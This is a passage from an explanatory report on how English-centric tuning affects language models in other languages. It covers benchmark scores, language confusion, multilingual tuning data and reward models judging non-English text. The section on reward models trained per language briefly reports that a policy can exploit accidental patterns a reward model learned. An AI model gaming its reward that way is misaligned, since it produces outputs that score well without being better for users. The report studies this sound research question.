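Ahuja and colleagues also tried translating the questions into English before giving them to the OpenAI models. This often improved results in low-resource languages, sometimes by a large margin. The models could therefore do some of the tasks but had trouble understanding the questions in their original language. English feedback might teach a model to reason more carefully or follow a format, but those skills won't help if the model can't understand a question in Burmese.

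OpenAI published its own figures for five African languages in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the safety and abilities of a later model. The test was a translated version of ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, with about 500 questions in each language. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model family behind an earlier free version of ChatGPT, got these scores:

| Language | Correct answers |
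|---|---|
| English | 80.3% |
| Swahili | 62.1% |
| Yoruba | 27.3% |
| Northern Sotho | 26.9% |
| Hausa | 26.1% |
| Amharic | 6.1% |

Most ARC questions have four options, so random guessing gives about 25%. With about 500 questions, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the scores in Yoruba, Northern Sotho and Hausa are no better than guessing. The Amharic score is far below what guessing on every question would give, so GPT-3.5 Turbo probably failed to give a usable answer to most of the Amharic questions.

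Swahili stands out among the five because GPT-3.5 Turbo answered most of the questions correctly, even though GPT-3's training data had only about 600,000 words of Swahili. OpenAI may have included more Swahili in GPT-3.5's data, or the model may have needed less of it because of what it had learned from other languages. The same model is fairly capable in some "low-resource" languages and useless in others.

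By the time of this test, OpenAI had been tuning its models on human feedback for years, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo still could not answer simple questions in Hausa. Any habits that carried over from English feedback had not made up for the model's missing knowledge of the language. The scores do not show how much RLHF contributed, because the card has none for the same model before tuning.

### Scores for newer OpenAI models

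OpenAI's models have since improved a great deal in these languages, though unevenly. On the same test, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored 93.9% in English, 58.5% in Hausa, 42.7% in Amharic and 37.4% in Northern Sotho. Its gap between English and Hausa was 35 points, down from 54 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gap for Northern Sotho grew slightly, from 53 points to 57, because the English score rose more than the Northern Sotho score. OpenAI had changed the tokenizer as well as the model and its training, so the gains can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

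OpenAI tested GPT-5, released in August 2025, on professionally translated versions of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from law to medicine. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* summarizes the results in 14 languages. GPT-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, did about as well as OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 in Brazilian Portuguese. It was slightly worse in Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and slightly better in Bengali, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Swahili and Yoruba. GPT-5-main, which answers without long reasoning, scored a little below o3 in every language.

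Scores rose slightly in Swahili and Yoruba and fell slightly in French and German, which suggests that the languages with the most text are no longer the first to improve. But MMLU is multiple choice, so it can miss clumsy Yoruba or an answer in the wrong language. The tables of contents in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) list no section on performance by language.

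## English-only against multilingual tuning in Llama, Command R and Tülu

OpenAI has not published tests that could show which stage of tuning made InstructGPT answer a Swedish request in English. But other developers have released both base and tuned versions of their models, and researchers at Cohere tuned the same base model with and without multilingual data.

### The Language Confusion Benchmark

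*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Language Confusion Benchmark, which measures how often models answer in the wrong language. It covers 15 widely spoken languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese.

In 2,600 of the prompts, a user writes in one of these languages, for example to ask in Spanish how to escape from a helicopter stuck in water. The model has to answer in the same language without being told to. In the other 4,500, the user writes in English and requests an answer in a different language, such as an essay in Korean on regulating artificial intelligence.

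The language-identification program fastText checks every line of more than four words in an answer. The answer passes only if all of those lines are in the right language. A second check looks for words in the wrong language in the answers that passed the first. In Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian, it searches for uncapitalized English dictionary words. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, it can detect only characters from another script, so it misses an English word in a Spanish answer. The word scores below are therefore averages over only the six languages listed above.

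If $R$ is the set of all answers, $E_L$ the answers with a line in the wrong language and $E_W$ those with a stray word, the two scores are

$$\text{line pass rate}=\frac{|R\setminus E_L|}{|R|},\qquad \text{word pass rate}=\frac{|(R\setminus E_L)\setminus E_W|}{|R\setminus E_L|}$$

The product of the line pass rate and the word pass rate is the share of answers that pass both checks. The word pass rate can mislead by itself because it is calculated only on answers that passed the line check. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one entirely in Arabic, its line pass rate is 1% but its word pass rate is 100%.

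Neither score measures quality. A base model that continues an Arabic question with five more Arabic questions passes both checks.

### Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo

The table gives line pass rates, in percent, for prompts in the user's language. The tuned versions are those Meta and Cohere released for general use.

| Model | Arabic | Hindi | Japanese | Korean | Vietnamese | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
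| Llama 2 70B, base | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 93.2 | 98.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, tuned | 0.3 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 96.7 | 97.9 | 87.9 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 90.0 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 21.7 | 23.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 12.1 |
| Command R, base | 94.9 | 81.0 | 93.9 | 94.2 | 83.0 | 68.1 | 85.9 |
| Command R, tuned | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 99.6 |

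Tuning almost completely stopped Llama 2 from answering in these six languages, even though its base model nearly always stayed in them. The tuned model did much better in some European languages, scoring 95.7% in Spanish and 88.9% in Russian, but only 59.0% in German.

Like InstructGPT, Llama 2 had mostly English pretraining data (about 90%), and Meta tuned it with SFT and then PPO on human preferences. Meta did not release the SFT-only version, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two stages either. Marchisio and colleagues infer from the results that Meta's tuning data was mostly English.

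Llama 3.1, which Meta released later in 2024, passed 99.0% of the time across all 15 languages. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 99.1% of the time. By then, OpenAI's models had largely stopped switching to English in the benchmark's languages, though the results don't show what OpenAI had changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo was less reliable when prompted in English to answer in another language, passing 89.8% of the time on those prompts and 75.0% on a subset with more complex tasks.

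### Command R with and without multilingual data

Marchisio and colleagues then tuned the 35-billion-parameter base model of Command R in two ways. One version received SFT on public English instruction data, followed by preference tuning in English. Preference tuning means any training on comparisons between answers, with or without a separate reward model. For the other, they added multilingual examples, mostly machine translations, so that 10% of the SFT data and 50% of the preference data were multilingual.

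| Version of Command R | Line pass rate, prompt in the user's language | Word pass rate, same prompts | Line pass rate, English prompt names another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2 | 98.7 | 1.1 |
| English SFT | 77.8 | 96.2 | 78.3 |
| English SFT and preference tuning | 74.3 | 90.9 | 85.7 |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3 | 95.5 | 78.2 |
| Multilingual SFT and preference tuning | 98.9 | 93.4 | 89.4 |

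In this model, English SFT lowered the line pass rate by 8.4 points, and English preference tuning lowered it by another 3.5. SFT with 10% multilingual data instead raised the rate to 98.3%, which left little for preference tuning to improve.

The averages hide large differences between languages:

| Language | Base | English SFT | English SFT and preference tuning | Multilingual SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
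| Arabic | 94.9 | 54.1 | 54.4 | 99.7 |
| Turkish | 92.0 | 64.0 | 51.0 | 96.8 |
| Hindi | 81.0 | 59.6 | 46.0 | 100.0 |
| Italian | 74.0 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 99.0 |
| Indonesian | 72.2 | 89.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| Chinese | 68.1 | 82.0 | 78.5 | 97.0 |

English SFT lowered the score for Arabic by 41 points but raised it for Italian by 22. The base model often translated an instruction instead of answering it, and a translation into English counts as the wrong language. English SFT probably raised scores where this was the main problem by teaching the model to answer, but it also made English answers more likely. English preference tuning then lowered the scores for Hindi and Turkish most, by 13 to 14 points each, and barely changed the score for Arabic.

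The English preference data contained no comparisons in Hindi or Turkish, so these further losses must have transferred from English. They are far smaller than the near-total switch to English that a slight preference for English answers could produce in theory. But that calculation assumed the reward model scored both Swedish and English answers to the same Swedish prompt, which never happened here. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning did include some prompts in other languages, so a direct preference for English could still have contributed there.

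Each version also comes from a single training run, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary if Cohere repeated the training. When the researchers generated the finished Command R's answers five times, its average line pass rate varied by half a point. The 3.5-point loss is much larger than that variation, but the 0.6-point gain from multilingual preference tuning is not.

When an English prompt named another language, preference tuning raised scores by 7.4 points with English data and 11.2 points with multilingual data. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that this task depends mainly on following English instructions such as "Reply in French", which English data teaches well. English-only tuning can therefore make a model better at using a language the user names but worse at inferring from the prompt which language to use. InstructGPT's two frog stories fit this pattern, since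 only the French request named a language.

The base model could also choose the right language without tuning when the prompt included five solved examples. It passed 99.0% of the time when the user wrote in the desired language and 95.0% when an English prompt named another language, both higher than any tuned version in the experiment. The examples were never in the language of the answer, so the model could not copy the language from them.

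### Stray English words after preference tuning

Preference tuning lowered the word pass rate in both versions, from 96.2% to 90.9% with English data and from 95.5% to 93.4% with multilingual data. The line pass rate may not show this drop. On the roughly 100 Russian prompts, English preference tuning barely changed the line pass rate, from 68.0% to 67.7%, but the share of answers with neither fault fell from 68% to 61%. With multilingual data, every Russian answer passed the line check before and after preference tuning, but the share with neither fault fell from 99% to 92%.

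Marchisio and colleagues offer a hypothesis for others to test, based on earlier findings about DPO. The DPO loss depends on how the probability of the preferred answer changes relative to that of the rejected answer. If training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected answer to a tenth of its earlier value, the loss falls even though both answers have become less likely. Probabilities must add up to 1, so other text becomes more likely. If training makes common English words less likely in this way, rare or unseen tokens become more likely, and some of them may be in the wrong language.

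The hypothesis does not fit the results easily. In these six languages, the word check counts only English words, which are what the English preference data contained. If tuning had made English words less likely everywhere, Japanese answers should have contained fewer of them. The hypothesis works only if the stray words were mostly rare English ones, or if tuning shifted probabilities differently in Japanese text than in English text.

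The researchers found that stray English words tended to appear where no single token was clearly the most likely to come next. They generated answers to 15 Chinese prompts with the finished Command R and found nine places where it switched to English. At those places, the model was choosing among 3.6 candidate tokens on average, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. The entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, was 1.23 at those places and 0.36 elsewhere.

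Sampling settings matter for the same reason, because raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. At a temperature of 0.3, the benchmark's usual setting, the finished Command R had a word pass rate of 96.3%. At 1.0, the setting used for InstructGPT's frog stories, the rate was 86.5%, and it was below 75% in Japanese and Chinese.

### How much multilingual data SFT needs

Multilingual tuning data can make a difference even when less than 10% of the examples are in languages other than English. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tuned PaLM 2, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages. They started with about 4,600 English instructions and answers and used Google Translate to translate them into 11 other languages. For each language, they compared a model's answers with those of a PaLM 2 tuned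 on the full set in that language. A larger PaLM 2 judged which answer was better, and a score of 50 meant the two models did equally well.

Tuning on one language alone helped in all the others. Even the model tuned on Hindi, which had the lowest average, scored above 30 in nine of the 11 other languages. Replacing 1% of the English examples with 40 examples spread over the other 11 languages, an average of fewer than four each, substantially improved scores in those languages. In another experiment, the tuning data contained only English, Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili. A similarly small number of multilingual examples also improved answers in Czech, Estonian, Hebrew, Hindi, Spanish and Chinese, which were not in the tuning data. When the researchers kept the number of examples fixed and added one language at a time, scores in these untrained languages rose until the data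 contained three or four languages and then leveled off.

Tuning on one language did not help related languages more than unrelated ones. Speakers of Croatian and Serbian can largely understand each other, but tuning on one did not help the other more than it helped other Slavic languages. Tuning on Croatian even helped Russian more than tuning on Serbian did, although Serbian and Russian were both written in Cyrillic in the experiment.

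If 40 examples are enough, it is surprising that InstructGPT still had trouble, since its demonstrations probably included 130 to 510 examples in other languages, a similar or larger share. One difference is that PaLM 2 hardly needed to learn which language to use. Shaham and colleagues checked 240 answers from models tuned on a language other than the prompt's, and 239 were in the prompt's language. The 40 examples therefore improved answers that were already in the right language, which does not show that so few could correct a model that had begun answering Swedish prompts in English.

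Shaham and colleagues suspect that PaLM 2 stayed in the right language because its pretraining was more multilingual than Llama's. This is plausible, but Cohere also built Command R for multilingual use, and English SFT still made it switch languages. The evidence for PaLM 2 is also limited, because the 240 answers came from models tuned on 12 languages, so only about 20 would have come from the model tuned on English.

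Of the languages in the main experiments, Swahili and Estonian come closest to being low-resource, but both were among the 50 languages with the most text in PaLM 2's pretraining data. The researchers compared the judge's choices with those of native speakers only in English, Spanish, Russian and Hebrew, so its judgments of Swahili are less certain.

Multilingual tuning does not necessarily take more computation, either. In *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) used the same amount of computation to tune one multilingual model as they did to tune a separate model for each language. The multilingual model did as well or better.

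### BLOOMZ and instructions in English

Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, used far more multilingual data. They tuned BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters pretrained on 46 languages. A version tuned only on English tasks was more than 50% more accurate than the base model at choosing the right ending for a passage in other languages. Another version, BLOOMZ, was tuned on tasks in all 46 languages, with English making up 39% of the data, and generally did better still.

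The instructions for BLOOMZ's tasks were all in English, however, even when the text to classify was in Spanish or Chinese. The researchers therefore trained a third version, BLOOMZ-MT, on a mix that included machine-translated instructions. They tested both models on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on which random guessing scores 33%.

| Model | Instructions in English | Instructions translated by people |
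|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 53.0% | 40.4% |
| BLOOMZ-MT | 49.0% | 43.9% |

Training on translated instructions made the model better at following them and worse at following English ones. The language of the instructions may also affect the language of the answer. In one published example, BLOOMZ answered in English when asked in another language to classify a film review. In its training data, the instructions and labels for such tasks were usually in English, whatever the language of the text being classified. A high share of multilingual text may therefore do little to help a model choose which language to answer in if the instructions are always in English.

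BLOOMZ's tuning data included several low-resource African languages, but it contained Twi, a language of Ghana, only as translation exercises. In tests on Swahili, BLOOMZ consistently did worse than mT0, a 13-billion-parameter model the researchers had tuned on the same data. They suggest that mT0's base model was pretrained on more Swahili. In general, the tuned BLOOM models did best in the languages with the most pretraining text.

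Tuning even helped in languages that the developers had not meant to include. The researchers estimated that BLOOM had seen only about 20 million tokens of Thai, included by accident, yet its XNLI score in Thai rose after tuning. To check whether a model could solve the test without understanding Thai, they measured how many characters differed between the two sentences in each pair. The average was 79 when the second sentence followed from the first and 82 when it contradicted it, a difference probably too small to explain the result. But the test only requires the model to choose among three labels, so it does not measure whether the model can write Thai.

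### Tülu's accidental multilingual data

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared several 7-billion-parameter models before and after each stage of tuning. Tülu 2 started from Llama 2, while Zephyr and Starling started from Mistral. All three went through SFT and then preference tuning based on GPT-4's judgments. The study also included Llama 2 Chat, although Meta had not released its SFT-only version.

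The tests covered nine languages: Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. The model had to extract the answer to a question from a passage in one test, and choose among four answers about a passage in the other. Tülu's tuning improved extraction in six of the nine languages and multiple-choice reading comprehension in all nine.

Tülu's developers meant to train an English model, but Ryan and colleagues ran language identification on its SFT data and found that 13.1% of the roughly 1.3 million examples were in other languages. Most of these came from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Spanish, French, Korean and Japanese each had more than 20,000 examples. Swahili and Telugu were not among the ten most common languages, so each had fewer than 3,800. Bengali had only 71.

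The SFT data for Zephyr was 99.9% English, and Zephyr got significantly worse at extraction in six of the nine languages. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the multilingual examples explain Tülu's gains. This fits the Command R experiment, but comparing Tülu with Zephyr provides weaker evidence because they also differ in their base models and in the kinds of tasks in their data. None of the models got significantly worse at reading comprehension in any language. That test measures only the probability the model assigns to the letters A to D, a format it can learn in English, whereas extraction requires the model to write the answer itself.

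Every model got worse at extraction in Bengali, by between 0.8% (Starling) and 12.7% (Llama 2 Chat). Tülu got 8.2% worse even though its data included 71 Bengali examples, more than the total of 40 examples across 11 languages that had helped PaLM 2. The number of examples is therefore not all that matters. Those 71 were a tiny part of Tülu's data, and its base model, Llama 2, was probably much weaker in Bengali than PaLM 2.

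The researchers also looked at varieties of English. They gave the models transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and another guesses it, and asked the models to name the word. For one of the Mistral-based models, SFT raised accuracy by 29 points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. Preference tuning changed the results much less than SFT did, as was also the case with Command R.

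### A reward model's opinions about countries

A biased reward model does not always produce a biased language model. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit such as "Which country has the best flag?" and had Starling's reward model score answers that named each of 181 countries. On average, it ranked the United States above 99.4% of the others. Its ranking also closely matched American public opinion, with a correlation of 0.85 to 0.93 with two Gallup polls. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.)

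The preferences of the language model trained against this reward model closely matched those of the other models built on Mistral, including the base model, rather than the reward model's ranking. Ryan and colleagues conclude that reward models have little influence on topics that do not come up in preference tuning. This is consistent with PPO, in which the policy learns only from scores for its own answers to the training prompts. If few of those prompts ask about countries, the reward model's ranking of countries rarely affects an update.

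The same reasoning may apply to languages. A reward model that underrates Swedish answers might do little direct harm if the training prompts contain no Swedish. But the experiment covers only one reward model and one topic, and the smaller losses in Command R's Hindi and Turkish show that preference tuning in English can affect other languages indirectly.

Tuning did shift the models' opinions in other ways. Ryan and colleagues compared the models' answers to survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Before tuning, Llama 2 agreed with Nigerian respondents 2.5 points more than with American ones. After tuning, it agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. All the models moved toward American opinions relative to those of Nigeria, Jordan and China, but not relative to those of Germany or Australia.

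### Where in the network the switch happens

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which adds to an internal state. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, examined these layers in the tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They used TunedLens, a tool that translates the state after any layer into the tokens the model would predict at that point.

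For prompts in Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Turkish alike, most of the top ten candidate tokens in the early and middle layers were English. When the model answered correctly, tokens in the right language overtook the English ones in the last few layers. When it switched to English, the English tokens stayed on top.

The researchers then tested how much a single token matters by replacing the first wrong-language token in each faulty answer with the one a multilingual-tuned version of Llama 3 would have written. The original model continued from there, and its line pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. The first English word evidently makes further English more likely, as expected of a model trained on documents that mostly stay in one language. The effect was weaker in some languages, and the rate reached only 37% in Hindi and 45% in Korean.

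To find the parts of the network responsible, Nie and colleagues measured how much each neuron (a small unit within a layer) increased the probability of the wrong token:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(v)=\log p(w\mid v+s)-\log p(w\mid s)$$

Here $w$ is the token at which the switch occurs, $v$ is the neuron's contribution and $s$ is the model's internal state without that contribution. The most important neurons were mostly in the last layers. The researchers selected the 100 whose importance fell most after multilingual tuning and set their activity to zero. Across 14 languages, the share of lines in the right language rose from 36% to 78%. Accuracy on XNLI fell by only 1.5 points, so the neurons were not essential to understanding.

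Nie and colleagues describe the edited model as comparable to a multilingual-tuned one for most languages, but their figures show a considerable gap. The multilingual-tuned model wrote 98% of lines in the right language, while the edited model reached only 50% in Japanese and 40% in Korean. Their method also needs a multilingual-tuned model for comparison.

These results locate the failure but don't show how tuning caused it, because the researchers did not run the same analysis on the base model. Llama 3's larger base model almost always stayed in the user's language, which suggests that English-centric tuning disrupts a step the base model can already perform. This would explain why so little multilingual data can prevent the problem, since tuning would need to preserve an existing ability rather than teach a new one.

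### A reward for staying in one language

Reinforcement learning can also produce language confusion without human preference data. *DeepSeek-R1*, a 2025 paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model trained without SFT and rewarded only for correct answers and the required format. R1-Zero learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering and became much better at mathematics, but it sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single chain. DeepSeek attributes this to the base model, which had trained mostly on those two languages. Nothing in the reward discouraged mixing.

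For the next model, R1, DeepSeek changed both stages of training. It began with SFT on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study by outside researchers, some of these were R1-Zero's own chains of reasoning, which DeepSeek had filtered and had people correct. DeepSeek then added a reward for language consistency to the reinforcement learning:

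$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

The program calculates the share of words in the chain of reasoning that are in the target language and adds it to the other rewards. If a correct answer earns 1, a correct solution with 70% of its reasoning in the target language scores 1.7, while a wrong one entirely in the target language scores 1. A correct solution therefore scores higher than a wrong one unless none of its reasoning is in the target language, in which case the two can tie.

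DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), can make even small differences in language matter. Like RLOO, it compares several answers to the same question, but it also divides by the standard deviation of their rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four answers are all correct and two of them have 2% of their words in another language, the rewards are 2, 2, 1.98 and 1.98. The mean is 1.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Once the model solves a question reliably, the rewards for its answers differ mainly because of language.

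The language reward slightly lowered R1's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find reasoning in one language easier to read. The model still often mixed languages during a later stage of reinforcement learning, especially when the prompts were in several languages, and DeepSeek used the reward there too.

InstructGPT's labelers had no explicit rule like this. A word count treats every answer the same way and doesn't require a labeler who reads the language. But it rewards clumsy Swedish as much as fluent Swedish, and DeepSeek applied it to the reasoning rather than to the final answer that the user reads.

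## English reward models judging other languages

During PPO, InstructGPT's reward model scored answers in every language that customers used, although it had learned almost entirely from rankings of English answers. Its scores for Swedish or Swahili answers could be useful only if its ability to judge English answers transferred to those languages. OpenAI published no test of this transfer, but other researchers have since tested newer reward models in up to 23 languages.

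### English comparisons against translated ones

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated about 86,000 English comparisons from five public datasets into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on each language version, starting from two tuned multilingual models with 3 billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. An appendix adds results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

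The test uses a translation of RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 English prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is right if it gives the better answer the higher score, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. The table shows the percentage correct for reward models trained on the English data and for those trained on that data translated into the test language.

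| Test language | Llama 3B, translated data | Llama 3B, English data | Qwen 3B, translated data | Qwen 3B, English data | Qwen 7B, translated data | Qwen 7B, English data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 70.7 |

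Among models with 3 billion parameters, the English-trained reward models scored highest in all four languages, by an average of 3 to 4%. Hong and colleagues call English a "lingua franca" for reward models. With 7 billion parameters, the advantage shrank to 0.4 points, and the model trained on Spanish translations scored highest in Chinese, at 73.2%.

Nearly three quarters of the English-trained models' advantage at smaller sizes comes from the reasoning questions, which cover mathematics and programming. These models did 11.7 points better on those questions, but no better on average on ordinary chat. They did 11 to 14 points worse on Chinese chat. Most of InstructGPT's customers asked for writing, ideas and conversation, so the chat results are more relevant here.

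The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of language from that of data quality, because only the English models trained on original text. The Llama model trained on Chinese translations judged 86.6% of reasoning questions correctly in English, so it had evidently learned something about judging reasoning. In Chinese, however, it judged only 52.6% correctly, compared with 79.3% for the English-trained model. Garbled code or formulas in the translations might have taught the Chinese-trained model a misleading rule for Chinese text, although the researchers did not check for this. Their results show that training on original English comparisons can work better than training on machine translations of them, but rankings by Korean speakers of answers written in Korean might have worked better than either.

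### An explanation from internal representations

Hong and colleagues suggest that English training transfers well because it changes the underlying model the least. A multilingual model has representations of text in many languages, and training on Korean comparisons may damage some of them.

To measure the damage, they gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and recorded its final internal state for each version. This produces five long lists of numbers, which form the rows of a matrix. The singular values of that matrix, $s_1$ to $s_5$ from largest to smallest, measure how far the rows spread out in different directions. The researchers calculated the share of the largest one:

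$$f(x)=\frac{s_1}{s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4+s_5}$$

$f(x)$ would be 1 if the five states were identical, and 0.2 if they had equal length and were all perpendicular to each other. A rise in $f(x)$ during training therefore means the model has become worse at keeping the languages apart.

English-trained reward models stayed closest to the models they started from, and Korean-trained ones moved furthest toward 1. The change was larger in Llama than in Qwen, and translated training data also lowered accuracy more in Llama. This fits the explanation, but it is a correlation across a handful of models. Poor translations could have caused both the change in representations and the lower accuracy. The researchers could have tested this by training on English text of deliberately reduced quality, such as English translated into Korean and back.

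Hong and colleagues also argue that the starting model must have learned from many languages. In Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, the vectors that represent tokens have similar lengths in all five languages. In OLMo-1B and SmolLM-1.7B, which were pretrained mainly on English, the vectors for English tokens differ in length from the rest. InstructGPT's reward model started from a GPT-3 whose pretraining data was 93% English, so it may have been more like OLMo and SmolLM. The study did not train reward models from those two, which would have tested how much this difference matters.

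### Using the reward models to train a policy

Hong and colleagues then used their reward models to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They translated 10,000 prompts into each language and had Qwen2.5 write four answers to each prompt. They then paired the answers the reward model rated best and worst, and trained Qwen2.5 on these pairs with DPO.

GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers by GPT-4 Turbo on 805 translated prompts. Training with the English reward model raised the win rate in all four languages, by up to 9.3 points in Spanish. The English reward model worked better than the target-language reward model in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and equally well in Chinese. No human speakers of these languages took part in the evaluation, so the results depend on GPT-4o's judgment of writing in them.

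### Reward models trained on human ratings in each language

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of translated training data. They trained six reward models on people's ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, with about 14,000 ratings in English and 8,000 in each of the other languages. They then used each model to improve summaries in all six languages. For dialogue, they used human comparisons in English, Spanish and Russian.

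They improved the answers with either PPO or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes several answers, here 64, and the reward model chooses one. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the language model. Win rates are against the supervised model's ordinary answers, so 50% means no improvement.

The table shows results for summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling. Accuracy is the share of human ratings in that language that the reward model predicted correctly. Win rates are based on PaLM 2's judgments.

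| Language of the summaries | Accuracy, reward model for that language | Accuracy, English reward model | Win rate, reward model for that language | Win rate, English reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.0 | 62.2 | 52.3 | 56.4 |
| Spanish | 72.3 | 67.9 | 62.4 | 66.1 |
| Russian | 65.7 | 66.3 | 63.6 | 70.7 |
| Turkish | 73.2 | 66.5 | 60.4 | 67.2 |
| Vietnamese | 71.3 | 70.8 | 58.0 | 63.1 |

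In Wu's test, the English reward model was less accurate than the reward models trained in the other languages for four of the five languages, and by 4 points on average across all five. Hong and colleagues found the English reward model more accurate by about the same margin. The results most likely differ because of the data. In Hong's test, the correct choices in every language came from English labels, and the competing reward models were trained on translations. In Wu's test, people had rated summaries in each language, so a reward model for German could learn what German raters liked.

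Yet the less accurate English reward model led to better summaries in all five languages, and GPT-4's evaluations supported this result. Wu and colleagues propose that a reward model learns accidental patterns from its training data, such as an association between certain German words and higher scores. A German language model can exploit this pattern by using those words. An English reward model has not learned it, so its errors would be harder to exploit and do less harm. Such exploitation would be an example of the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

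There is little direct evidence for this. Wu and colleagues tried to predict each reward model's scores from only the words in the summary. Word counts explained 65% of the variation when the reward model scored summaries in its own language and 63% when it scored summaries in another. That difference is small to account for a 5-point gap in win rates. The English reward model also had more training data, although the amount of data did not explain how the six reward models ranked overall.

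### What human judges thought

People judged only the English and Spanish outputs. They preferred the PPO model's Spanish summaries to the supervised model's 65.9% of the time when PPO used the English reward model, and 62.7% when it used the Spanish one. With 250 comparisons each, both are clear improvements, but the difference between them could be due to chance.

The evidence is weaker for dialogue, which is closer to what InstructGPT did. The best result, a 71.4% preference rate, came from a Spanish reward model choosing English answers. When an English reward model chose Spanish answers, people preferred them only 52.0% of the time, compared with 65.0% when PaLM 2 was the judge and 58.0% when GPT-4 was. With about 100 human comparisons, the margin of error is around 10 points, so the human result is consistent with a moderate improvement or none.

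Some of the preferences that transfer may be as simple as a preference for a certain answer length. A rule based only on length predicted people's choices in Spanish dialogue 68.1% of the time, and the English reward model did so 68.4% of the time. The dialogue reward models agreed with the length rule in only 72.6% of cases, but that is more than the 56.6% expected if their errors were unrelated. Length means much the same in every language, so a reward model could transfer this preference even with a limited ability to process Spanish.

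Wu and colleagues also tested a situation common for smaller languages, in which the supervised examples must come from English too. They machine-translated English articles and summaries for SFT, then used PPO with the English reward model. In Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, the resulting model still beat one fine-tuned on original examples in 52% to 60% of comparisons, as judged by PaLM 2. In German, it won only 29%, which the researchers attribute to training settings they had not adjusted for each language. Translated examples hurt best-of-n sampling more than PPO, because best-of-n can only choose among answers the supervised model already writes.

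### How far accuracy falls outside English

An English reward model can judge Korean as well as the alternatives do, but much less accurately than it judges English. Hong's English-trained Llama model scored 90.0% on the original RewardBench and 70.2% to 79.3% on the translations.

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap more widely by translating RewardBench into 23 languages (counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately) and testing more than 20 models. Some were classifiers that output a score, like InstructGPT's reward model. Others were language models trained with DPO, whose probabilities imply a score, or general chat models prompted to choose the better answer.

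The prompted chat models lost an average of 3% outside English, while the other two kinds lost more than 8%. For the ten best models, the losses also depended on the task:

| Task | Average change from English, in points |
|---|---|
| Chat | −6.2 |
| Difficult chat | −5.6 |
| Safety | −6.0 |
| Reasoning | −2.3 |

The seven prompted models in this group lost only 1.7 points on chat, but the two classifiers and the DPO model lost 10 to 21. InstructGPT's reward model was also a classifier, so the larger losses are the better guide to how it would perform in other languages.

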